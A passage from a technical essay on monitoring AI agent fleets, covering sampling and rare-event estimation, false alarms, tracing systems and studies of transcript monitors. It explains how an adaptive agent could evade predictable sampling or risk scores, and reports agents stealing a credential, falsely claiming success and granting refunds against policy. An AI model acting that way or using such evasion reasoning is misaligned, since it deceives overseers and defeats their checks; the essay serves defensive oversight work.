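In a typical week the reader finds four dangerous runs in the risky group and none in the other. The weighted estimate is 4 × 2 = 8 dangerous runs a week, whereas ignoring the weights would give 4/70,000 × 7 million, or 400. In about one week in a hundred, the sample also catches a dangerous run from the other group, which adds 198 to the estimate. Over many weeks the estimates average ten, the correct figure, but in almost every week the sample misses both dangerous runs outside the risky group. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous runs in a sample of 35,000 from the other group is compatible with almost 600 dangerous runs in that group.

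*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses the same correction in a study of add-on packages for agents. Only 11.5% of the packages included scripts, but the researchers made scripted packages 40% of their sample to have enough to study. Each scripted package therefore counts as 0.115/0.40, or about 0.29, of a package in estimates for the whole population.

Pinterest samples this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. The system selects items with a probability based on the number of views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model then labels them. The score affects the chance of selection but not the label. The designers also add a small constant to every score, which keeps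 the chance of selection above zero for every item in the sampling pool. This matters because weighting cannot correct for a group that the operator never samples.

Uneven weights make some estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues track this loss with the effective sample size, which is (Σa)²/Σa² for weights a. In the example above, 70,000 runs with weights of 2 and 198 have an effective sample size of about 35,700. For estimating something spread evenly across the fleet, such as the overall failure rate, the stratified sample is only about half as useful as a plain sample of the same size.

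### Rates too low to observe

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know how often it will do something nobody has yet seen it do. But the developer's budget won't allow enough runs of the model to measure how often the rarest events happen.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

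To avoid drawing so many answers, they use importance sampling on the model itself. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, draw answers x from this altered version, and calculate

estimate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the altered model's. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely gets a weight of 1/1,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

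The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering. The estimates also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave when the public uses it.

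In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this variation between prompts by extrapolating from the worst ones. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

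Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of what it was. If the trend continues, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of 10^−4.5, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400.

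The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. In multiple-choice tests of power-seeking and similar behaviour, the forecast probabilities were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

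They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the sampling formula again, with a different probability for each query. The result can be high even if every individual probability is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that it occurs at least once is 63%.

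The method assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. It also depends on just ten data points. The researchers checked it on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, so using it for billions of queries requires further extrapolation.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) return to a single fixed prompt but estimate the probability of much rarer events. They calculate that plain sampling would take around 100 billion outputs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10%. Instead, they train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then weight its outputs by p/q, as Angell and colleagues do. The training needs no examples of the event because it can reward something related, such as issuing a delete command when the event of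 interest is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data.

It is hard to make the event common without favouring only a few of the ways it can happen. If the copy rarely takes some route to the event that the original model would take, the estimate will usually be too low, and the occasional sample that does take that route will have an enormous weight. The training therefore penalises the copy for departing from the original, and adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the weights are.

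The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly the appearance of a particular word in a short text. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely in another way. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including the computation used for training, the method was still more than 800 times as efficient. For common events, training takes more computation than it saves. For one sequence of words with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling.

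These results are very good, but the events were much simpler than a credential theft. The method needs a training signal that covers all the important routes to the event. Uniform weights in a sample can't prove that the signal covers them all, because a missed route doesn't appear in the sample.

Other methods break one rare event into more likely stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion could consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this idea to the internal activations of very small models. They report that some earlier methods often find no example of the rarest events and return an estimate of exactly zero, which would be dangerously reassuring in a safety review. They also find that the best method depends on the consequences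 of errors. A method that tends to overestimate can be preferable if missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a version that needs no training and, as the model writes, shifts sampling towards partial outputs that seem more likely to lead to the rare event.

All of these methods estimate how often a model would do something the researchers have already defined. They could help an operator decide how much monitoring a fleet needs, but they can't find a specific past incident in the logs, such as the theft of a token.

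### False alarms when danger is rare

Reading every run avoids the sampling problem but can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a monitor reads all 1 million runs a day and flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1.3 of the 1.4 dangerous runs a day, along with about 1,000 harmless runs, so only about one flag in 780 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take 83 hours a day.

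If π is the share of runs that are dangerous, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. Improving the hit rate to 100% would raise precision only from one in 780 to one in 700. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 780,000.

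*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer networks. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagines a small site that logs 1 million records and has two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, even a detector that catches every intrusion produces about 100 false alarms for two real ones. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, that detector needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Dangerous runs in the imaginary fleet are 14 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions.

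Tests of monitors can conceal this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of bad runs than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. At one setting, the detector caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of good runs. The paper calculates that its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. If a detector caught 63% of dangerous runs and flagged 10% of the others on the imaginary fleet, about one in 110,000 flags would be correct. To avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is, Pramod and colleagues report the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. This makes monitors easier to compare, but a 10% false-alarm rate could give the fleet's operator 100,000 false alarms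 a day.

False alarms also spoil estimates of the rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. An operator who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

To correct the fleet's count, the operator subtracts about 1,000 false alarms from about 1,001 flags. If the operator believes the false-alarm rate is 0.099% when it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate rises from 1.4 dangerous runs a day to about 12.5.

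Sampling doesn't improve precision. A monitor that reads a random 10% of runs produces 100 false alarms and 0.13 true ones a day, the same ratio as when it reads every run. A second check on the flagged runs can improve precision. If the monitor reads every run and the second check passes 90% of the correctly flagged runs and 1% of the false alarms, about ten false alarms and 1.2 true ones remain each day. This requires the second check to make different mistakes from the first, but two language models reading the same transcript may well make the same ones.

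Dangerous runs can also be easier to find when they cluster. Suppose the fleet's runs come in sessions of ten, and an analyst opens only sessions with at least two flags. If false alarms are independent, the analyst will open about four or five harmless sessions a day, and will almost certainly open a session with ten dangerous runs. But if those ten runs were in ten different sessions, almost all would go unread. In practice, false alarms probably cluster too, since one unusual but harmless task can set off the monitor repeatedly.

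### When an agent or attacker can adapt

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone will read the run. It might not if the rule for choosing what to read is predictable. If the operator reads every hundredth run, or only the first 20 steps of each, an attacker who learns the rule can act only where the operator won't read. The chance of detection then falls to zero, even though the operator reads as much as before.

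A random rule is harder to exploit. An attacker who knows that the operator keeps 10% of runs still can't tell which ones, so each attempt has a 10% chance of being kept, and the chance that at least one of ten is kept is 65%. The attacker can reduce this risk only by making fewer attempts. The operator must either hide the choice from the agent during the run or wait until the run has ended to make it.

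An attacker may learn what keeps a risk score low, which makes sampling by risk score partly predictable. In the stratified example, if all ten dangerous runs avoided the signs that put a run in the risky group, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 99.6% to 4.9%, about half the chance with a plain 1% sample.

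## Experiments with sampled network traffic and software traces

Engineers who run large software systems know that a small sample will probably miss any particular request, but many still use one. The best-known defence of this practice is Google's *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), which describes how the company traced requests across its servers and why it recorded so few of them.

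### Google's case for tracing one request in a thousand

One web search at Google could involve thousands of machines, so an engineer who knew only that searches had become slow couldn't tell which machine was responsible. Dapper, Google's tracing system, recorded which machines handled a request, in what order, and how long each one took. On one web search cluster, recording every request made searches 16.3% slower on average. Recording one request in 16 made them 2.1% slower, which was within the measurement error. Dapper's first production version recorded about one request in 1,024, and some busy services recorded as few as one in 10,000.

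Sigelman and colleagues argue that such low rates do little harm in a busy service, because if a notable pattern occurs once, "it will surface thousands of times". At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, a pattern that occurs 5,000 times has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one trace. For someone trying to find out why searches are slow, one example is often as useful as another.

An event that occurs once has a 0.1% chance of being recorded. At the same sampling rate, the operator of the imaginary fleet would have about a 1% chance each week of recording at least one of the ten dangerous runs. Faults in ordinary software tend to recur, since the same code usually does the same thing given the same input. But the credential theft depended on an employee having left a token in one project's files and on the agent lacking one permission. The theft might never happen again in that form, and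 even if it did, the first one could already have done the damage.

The Dapper paper acknowledges that services with less traffic may miss important events at low sampling rates, which is part of this problem. It describes ongoing work to replace the fixed rate with an adaptive one that aims for a set number of traces per unit of time. It also says that a service with dozens of requests a second can trace them all without too much overhead. The imaginary fleet starts about 12 runs a second, so by that reasoning its operator should trace every run instead of sampling.

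Agent records are bulkier than Dapper's, though. Dapper's record of one operation averaged 426 bytes and included the operation's name but not the data that passed through it, because that data could be private. At that size, the fleet's 50 million daily steps would fill 21 gigabytes a day. If each step came with 10 kilobytes of text, they would fill 500 gigabytes a day, about half of what Google's sampled traces took up daily in 2010. Storing everything for a while therefore looks affordable for a fleet of this size. Having a monitor or a person read it all would probably cost more.

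Google also sampled a second time, before storing the traces centrally. Dapper converted each trace's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace if the number fell below a cutoff. Every machine's record of a request carried the same identifier, so this kept or dropped whole traces. The Dapper team could adjust the amount of data stored by changing only the cutoff. The two sampling rates multiply, so if the second round kept half the traces, a request's chance of reaching storage would fall from one in 1,024 to one in 2,048. An engineer who knew only the first rate would overestimate that chance.

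Engineers investigating errors at Google faced the same gap. A separate service collected error reports from running programs, but it could link a report to a trace only if Dapper had sampled the request in which the error occurred. For an error that happened once, an engineer would usually have had the report but no trace.

### Attacks in sampled network traffic

Network operators face a similar choice with packets, the small units in which data travels. A flow is a series of packets with the same source, destination, ports and protocol, so it corresponds roughly to one connection. In 2006, two groups of researchers took recorded traffic, discarded part of it, and checked how visible the attacks still were.

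In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, Mai, Chuah and colleagues sampled traffic from the backbone of a major internet provider in four ways. Random packet sampling keeps each packet with a fixed probability, and random flow sampling keeps or drops whole flows. Smart sampling and sample-and-hold favour large flows because engineers designed them to measure who uses the most bandwidth. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set all four methods to keep about the same number of flows.

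Their first detector looked for sudden jumps in the number of new flows. It found 21 jumps in 17 hours of complete traffic, and fewer in most of the samples:

| | 1 packet in 10 | 1 packet in 100 | 1 packet in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flows kept (all methods) | 36.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Jumps found, random packet sampling | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Jumps found, random flow sampling | 21 | 18 | 13 |
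| Jumps found, smart sampling | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumps found, sample-and-hold | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the jumps came from a surge of small flows, which is why the two methods that favour large flows did badly. They kept the traffic needed for billing and capacity planning but discarded most of the small flows that caused the jumps. The researchers didn't identify the cause of each jump, so some of the 21 that the detector found in the full data may not have been attacks.

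Even unbiased sampling makes jumps harder to see, because it adds noise of its own. Suppose the number of new flows per second has mean λ and variance σ². If the operator keeps each flow with probability p, the variance of the sampled count is approximately

p²σ² + λp(1 − p)

The variance of the sampled count is the sum of the original variation, scaled down along with the traffic, and the noise from choosing flows at random. Suppose a network has 1,000 new flows a second with a standard deviation of 100. A jump to 1,500 is five standard deviations above normal. In a 1% sample, the mean is 10, the variance is 1 + 9.9, and the standard deviation is about 3.3. The same jump, now from 10 to 15, is only 1.5 standard deviations. In the recorded traffic, sampling noise made up almost 80% of the variance at a sampling interval of 1,000.

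Port scans gave a different result. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses or ports to find one that responds. One detector that Mai and colleagues tested treats a flow with only an opening packet as a failed connection, and a source with many failed connections as a scanner. On the full traffic, it caught 79.6% of the known scanners. When the researchers kept one packet in 10, it caught slightly more, about 81%, but its false alarms tripled because sampling had reduced many ordinary connections to their opening packet, which made harmless computers look like scanners. At one packet in 500, there were too few flows left to judge, and the detector caught only 45.6%.

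Sampling whole flows avoided these extra false alarms because each sampled flow was complete. The detector's success rate also fell much less, by 15% at the equivalent of one packet in 500. The same would probably apply to agents. A monitor that sees isolated steps could miss a theft, and it could also mistake harmless work for one, for instance if the sample contained a request made with an administrator's token but not the earlier step in which a user supplied that token. However, a router has to match every packet to its flow before it can sample flows, and in 2006 Mai and colleagues considered that this required too much memory and processing to be practical.

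Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues studied a single attack, the Blaster worm, in more detail in a paper in the Software Engineering Institute's *FloCon 2006 Proceedings* (2006). Blaster spread in August 2003 by trying to connect to large numbers of computers. The researchers reconstructed approximate packets from a week of the Swiss academic network's complete flow records, then sampled them at rates of one in 10, 100, 250 and 1,000. They removed the worm's packets to get a picture of normal traffic and measured how far the traffic with the worm departed from it, without running a detector.

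The effect of sampling depended on the metric. Multiplying the sampled packet count by the sampling interval gives a good estimate of the total, but the worm accounted for less than 1% of packets, so it barely showed in packet counts even without sampling. It stood out clearly in the number of flows in the full records, but most of that signal vanished in the samples, because sampling usually misses every packet in a flow of only one or two.

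The third measure was entropy, the quantity H used earlier for uncertainty, here computed over the traffic's destination addresses. It is low when most traffic goes to a few addresses and high when traffic spreads over many. The worm raised entropy by connecting to a huge range of addresses. Brauckhoff and colleagues found that this increase shrank only slightly, even when they sampled just one packet in 1,000. It also shrank slowly when they deleted up to 90% of the worm's packets to imitate a weaker attack.

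This is the most encouraging result for sampling, but it comes from one worm on one network. *Influence of Data-Reduction Techniques on Traffic Anomaly Detection* reports less favourable results from a broader test, which applied an entropy-based detector to a week of traffic from two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Geant in Europe. The operators had already sampled this traffic, and the researchers thinned it further. Heavier sampling and longer time windows both reduced the number and variety of anomalies found, since the most common kinds were often the least affected. Heavy sampling also increased the share of false alarms, and longer windows sometimes merged separate events into one. People checked the detector's alarms but not the hundreds of millions of data points without one, so the researchers could not tell what share of real events it missed.

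Entropy and flow sampling worked well in these experiments because the attacks involved many connections. Random flow sampling could find 13 of 21 jumps with 1.5% of the flows because each jump contained so many flows that some were bound to be sampled. A theft that uses one connection has a 1.5% chance of being sampled at the same rate. It also barely changes the entropy. If the fleet's agents make a million requests in a day and one goes to an address that no agent has contacted before, the entropy of the destinations changes by at most about 0.00002 bits.

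### Head sampling and tail sampling step by step

Tracing systems such as Dapper use head sampling. When a request arrives, the system gives it an identifier and decides at random whether to trace it. A flag recording that decision travels with the request, and each machine records its part of the work, called a span, only if the flag is set. The machines send their spans to a central system, which uses the identifier to join them into one trace. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger, a widely used open-source tracing tool, traces 0.1% of requests by default.

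Head sampling adds little overhead because the machines do almost no work for the 99.9% of requests they don't trace. This also means that nobody can recover a trace if one of those requests later turns out to matter. An agent that could read the sampling flag during its run would also know whether the system was tracing it.

With tail sampling, every machine records every request and sends all the spans to a collector, a program that holds them in memory until it decides which traces to keep. A 2022 OpenTelemetry guide describes a collector that waits 30 seconds by default after a trace's first span and holds up to 50,000 traces. It then checks each trace against the operator's rules. A rule might keep traces that contain an error, took longer than five seconds, or have a particular value in a field. Another rule can keep a random share of the rest. The collector drops any trace that matches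 no rule.

The wait is a compromise, because the collector can't be sure that a trace is complete. If a span arrives after the decision, the trace may be missing pieces. All the spans of a trace also have to reach the same collector, so an operator with several collectors needs another layer of software to direct the spans, and more memory as traffic grows.

Zhang and colleagues found in tests that tail sampling with OpenTelemetry's software cut an application's throughput in half and sent up to 200 megabytes a second from each machine. It also needs about 100 times the collector capacity of 1% head sampling, because it processes 100 times as many traces. They report that some commercial services accept less than 350 kilobytes a second from each machine, and above their limits switch to head sampling or drop individual spans. An operator with a rule to keep every error could then lose some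 during a surge in traffic, when errors may be most likely.

Both methods can also distort statistics. OpenTelemetry's guide warns that a system that receives 25% of traces without the sampling rate will calculate incorrect totals and percentiles. Dapper avoided this by storing the sampling probability with each trace so that analysts could weight the sample correctly.

### Retroactive sampling

Zhang and colleagues built a tracing system called Hindsight to get the benefits of tail sampling without most of its overhead. They noticed that writing a record into a machine's own memory takes far fewer resources than sending it over the network and processing it centrally, so Hindsight records everything but sends very little. They compare it to a car's dashboard camera that saves its recent footage only after a sudden jolt.

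Each machine writes its spans for every request into a fixed area of memory. As a request moves between machines, it leaves "breadcrumbs" that record which other machines it has visited. Developers add triggers to their programs, short checks for symptoms such as an error code or an unusually long delay. When a trigger fires on one machine, Hindsight follows the breadcrumbs to the other machines that handled the request, and each sends its part of the trace to the central system. If no trigger fires, the machines eventually overwrite the data, starting with the request they handled least recently. Zhang and colleagues think that keeping data for tens of seconds is enough, because a trigger usually fires within seconds if it fires at all.

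A trigger can also collect related traces. If a request is delayed in a queue, the cause may be a different request ahead of it, which a trace of the delayed request alone wouldn't show. Head sampling at 0.1% would record both requests only one time in a million.

The researchers tested Hindsight on Hadoop's file system, a benchmark of many small cooperating services, and another benchmark based on records from Alibaba. Recording added nanoseconds of work per operation. The system handled gigabytes of data a second on each machine and gathered the relevant traces within tens of milliseconds of detecting a symptom. Head sampling at 0.1% would have kept traces for only about one problem request in 1,000. Tail sampling could have kept traces for all of them, but with the lower throughput and extra network traffic described above.

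These results are strong, but they apply only to problems that a trigger has detected. The researchers deliberately limited Hindsight to symptoms that a program can recognise and that appear soon after their cause. If no trigger fires for a serious problem, Hindsight discards its trace, just as head sampling would.

### Applying these methods to agents

The credential run has no such symptom. It produced no error, and stealing the token may have made it faster than a run in which the agent asked for help. An operator who used OpenTelemetry's rules for errors and slow requests, without also keeping a random sample of traces, would drop the trace every time. A long run is also weak evidence of a problem, since the task may simply be large.

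Both methods can also use rules about events other than errors. A tail-sampling rule could keep every run that used an administrator's token, and a Hindsight trigger could fire when an agent used a credential that didn't belong to its account. But these rules require tool arguments and permissions, which many logs omit.

A monitor could act as the trigger instead, by reading each run and marking the suspicious ones for storage. It could be far less selective than a monitor that alerts people. If it wrongly marked 10% of harmless runs, the operator would have to store about 100,000 extra runs a day. At 500 kilobytes each, they would take up 50 gigabytes, and storing that much data is a far smaller burden than having people check 100,000 alerts.

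A bigger obstacle is that an agent's run can last much longer than a collector waits. Suppose a run lasts 20 minutes and the agent uses the stolen token in minute 12. A collector that waits 30 seconds would decide whether to keep the trace when the agent had taken only one or two of its 50 steps. Hindsight's breadcrumbs wouldn't solve this. The machine running the agent might keep its part of the record, because it would be handling the run until the end. But the server that received the stolen token would handle only one request from that run, and with a 30-second buffer it would overwrite its record long before a monitor read the finished transcript in minute 20.

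An operator could lengthen both periods. At 12 runs a second, a collector that waited 20 minutes would hold about 14,000 runs, well within OpenTelemetry's default limit of 50,000 traces. At 500 kilobytes each, those runs would take up 7 gigabytes. If runs lasted two hours, the collector would need to hold about 83,000 of them, or 42 gigabytes, which exceeds the default limit but fits in the memory of a large server. Tracing systems use short buffers because busy websites handle so many requests. Agents are much slower, and the nanoseconds that Hindsight saves hardly matter when a language model takes seconds to choose each step.

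Collecting related traces could be especially useful after a hijacking. If a monitor caught one agent sending data to an outside server, a trigger could save every other run that had read the same web page, including runs the monitor had scored as harmless. Those runs may have happened hours earlier, so this too would need a much longer buffer than Zhang and colleagues propose.

In *Anomaly Sampling*, Moore (2006) observes that most traffic-sampling systems are designed to count large volumes accurately, and proposes sampling for new information instead, such as a computer using a service it has never used before. Applied to agents, this approach would select the first use of an administrator's token, even if it caused no error or delay, and the first request to an attacker's server. But agents do new things all the time. A coding agent opens unfamiliar files in almost every task, and an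 agent comparing hotel prices may visit dozens of websites for the first time, so a rule that kept everything new could keep most runs. A narrower rule, covering only new credentials and new destinations for outgoing data, would keep fewer runs but would miss an agent that misused a credential it had used before.

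## Experiments with AI monitors reading full and shortened agent records

A rule such as "keep every run that uses an administrator's token" only covers dangers its writer thought of. A language model that reads whole transcripts could flag a theft that no rule describes, if the transcript includes the relevant steps and the model detects them. Researchers have mostly tested such monitors on benchmark runs, where they can compare the monitor's findings with the benchmark's score or with errors they planted.

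### Reading the transcripts behind a score

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks that covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They had GPT-5 read 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth, using Docent, a tool that searches transcripts for behaviour matching a written description. Each description began as a simple question, which the researchers refined until it worked like a decision tree. On one benchmark, for example, a run counted as a tool failure only if the agent failed at the same action at least twice in a row without changing its approach.

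Some transcripts contained mistakes much worse than the score suggested. On an airline benchmark, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. Another paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the charge. Agents also broke instructions in runs that counted as successful. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, GPT-5 found violations in 45% of successful runs and 67% of failed ones.

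Reading the transcripts also revealed that the airline agent's instructions included examples taken from the benchmark's test questions, which made its scores meaningless. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on those runs before they noticed, and they discarded the scores. The bad bookings come from the same runs. They still show what a score can leave out, but not how often a properly configured agent would make bookings like these.

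People checked 116 of GPT-5's judgements and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. The researchers checked only for false alarms because finding missed cases would have meant reading many long, unflagged transcripts. The study therefore gives good evidence that the reported behaviour happened, but it can't rule out worse behaviour in the runs that GPT-5 did not flag.

Kirgis and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, used Docent in a 2026 study of 13 models on the airline benchmark and found that the score could also be too low. Half of the 50 tasks had faults: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When those tasks were removed, the average rate at which models succeeded on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

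They then looked at 13 of the remaining tasks, in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy didn't allow. A company comparing only the success rates would have had no reason to prefer either model.

For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise making the monitor as sensitive as possible and having people filter out the false alarms. That is sensible for a benchmark with a few thousand runs, but the imaginary fleet could produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

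Cao and colleagues also measured how much the violations they found in reported successes change a reliability score. In their tests, models completed between 18% and 58% of tasks in all four attempts. When the researchers stopped counting successes with violations, the range fell to between 2% and 24%, and the ranking of the models changed. They also examined 131 cases by hand. Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations mostly involved breaking or misstating company policy, while GPT-5's were spread across several kinds. A single success rate leaves out this breakdown, which a company could use to decide what to fix.

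Scoring an agent by its lowest result instead of its average helps only if the right checks can lower the score. *Willful Disobedience* describes a customer with seven flight reservations who asked an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got a perfect benchmark score. The paper's checking tool, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tests the transcript against them, gave it 85 out of 100. The tool caps the overall score at the lowest result among its most important checks, so good results elsewhere can't average away a bad one. But the check that lowered the score here was about subjective comments and overly polite phrasing, which seems less important than the agent's failure to confirm that the cancellations went through.

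All these studies had a benchmark's grade to compare with the transcript. A deployed agent usually has no grader, so the operator may have to rely on the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which the agent claimed success but the benchmark recorded a failure. An operator who believed these claims would count those runs as successes, along with runs that reached the right result by improper means.

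### Sending findings to people by severity

Boston and colleagues tested the next stage, in which an operator sorts the monitors' findings by severity and shows people only the worst. They used an early-stage agent that performs an audit procedure to find liabilities missing from a company's accounts. Each of 120 fictional manufacturing companies had a bundle of ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, the researchers also made a version with one planted error, for example a total that didn't add up or a supplier whose details differed between documents. The agent ran 220 times, once on each company's clean bundle and once on each of the 100 versions with an error.

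The researchers knew of two defects in the agent. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. The agent reported no errors in any run.

The monitors didn't rely on the agent's own reports. They applied fixed rules and statistical tests to data about how it worked, such as how completely it filled in the expected fields and how long each stage took. The system then sent "marginal" findings to automated tracking and "critical" ones to people:

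| Scope of the monitors | Marginal findings | Critical findings |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run | 10,136 | 0 |
| One run compared with the others | 74 | 23 |
| Structure of the system | 0 | 220 |
| Total | 10,210 | 243 |

This cut the number of findings for people to investigate by a factor of 43, but about 90% of the findings sent to them were caused by a fault in the simulator. The structural monitor compared the number of documents the agent processed with the number it should have processed. It raised one critical finding in every run because the simulator had counted ten hidden files created by macOS as documents. The agent had processed all ten real ones. Boston and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but their discussion still describes the findings as evidence of documents lost during processing. Without them, only 23 critical findings remain.

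None of this helped with the planted errors. The monitors produced the same pattern of findings whether or not a company's documents contained one, although the researchers had expected the amount of variation in the findings to distinguish the two groups. The agent applied the invoice template to everything, so it generated about 46 findings per run regardless of what the documents said. Anyone who opened the documents could have found the errors, so this is a case of events that were kept but not acted on.

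Severity routing sorts only the findings that monitors produce, so a planted error that led to no finding of its own went to neither queue. The severity labels also depended on which monitor raised the finding. All 23 findings from one of the two monitors comparing runs were critical, and all 74 from the other were marginal. If the imaginary fleet used the same design, and a monitor whose findings always counted as marginal noticed the stolen credential, the theft would go to automated tracking along with thousands of trivial findings.

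The routing also mishandled the most useful discovery. More than 10,000 of the marginal findings came from one monitor and had one cause, the invoice template, which was hiding the planted errors. Each finding may well have been marginal on its own, but together they revealed the fault that the developers most needed to fix. The system sent all of them to automated tracking. Counting the findings from each monitor would have drawn attention to the fault, since almost no healthy system would produce 46 similar findings in every run.

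One synthetic test can't show how often severity routing loses dangerous events in real use. Boston and colleagues point out that the errors disappeared so completely because the defects affected every document in the same way. A defect that affected only long documents, for instance, might have left errors in short ones detectable. The errors were also common, appearing in 100 of 220 runs, and they were bookkeeping errors in the documents, not misconduct by the agent. Because the monitors couldn't tell which runs had errors, the experiment provides little evidence about whether routing would send a detected danger to the right place.

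Severity labels also depend on people or models applying them consistently. Atla, which sells evaluation tools, reports in its post *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* that human reviewers agreed strongly about where in a transcript an error occurred, scoring 0.865 where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.094 on the type of error, even though they often wrote similar comments about it. People might agree more about severity than about error type. Still, the result is a good reason for operators to store the location and written explanation along with the label.

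### Summarising the summaries

A severity label reduces a run to one word. A summary keeps more, and a model can read hundreds of summaries together to look for patterns that no single run would reveal. Anthropic began using this method, called hierarchical summarisation, after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the process in February 2025:

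1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. This reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens of text, covering what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the different kinds of use and any possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
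3. The model also assigns the report to a harm category, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions tell it to flag obviously harmful use even if no definition covers it.
4. A person reads the reports that the categories bring forward. If a report does seem to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One request doesn't show which, but a report on hundreds of them might. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms didn't specifically include. This is an advantage over a classifier trained to detect a fixed set of harms.

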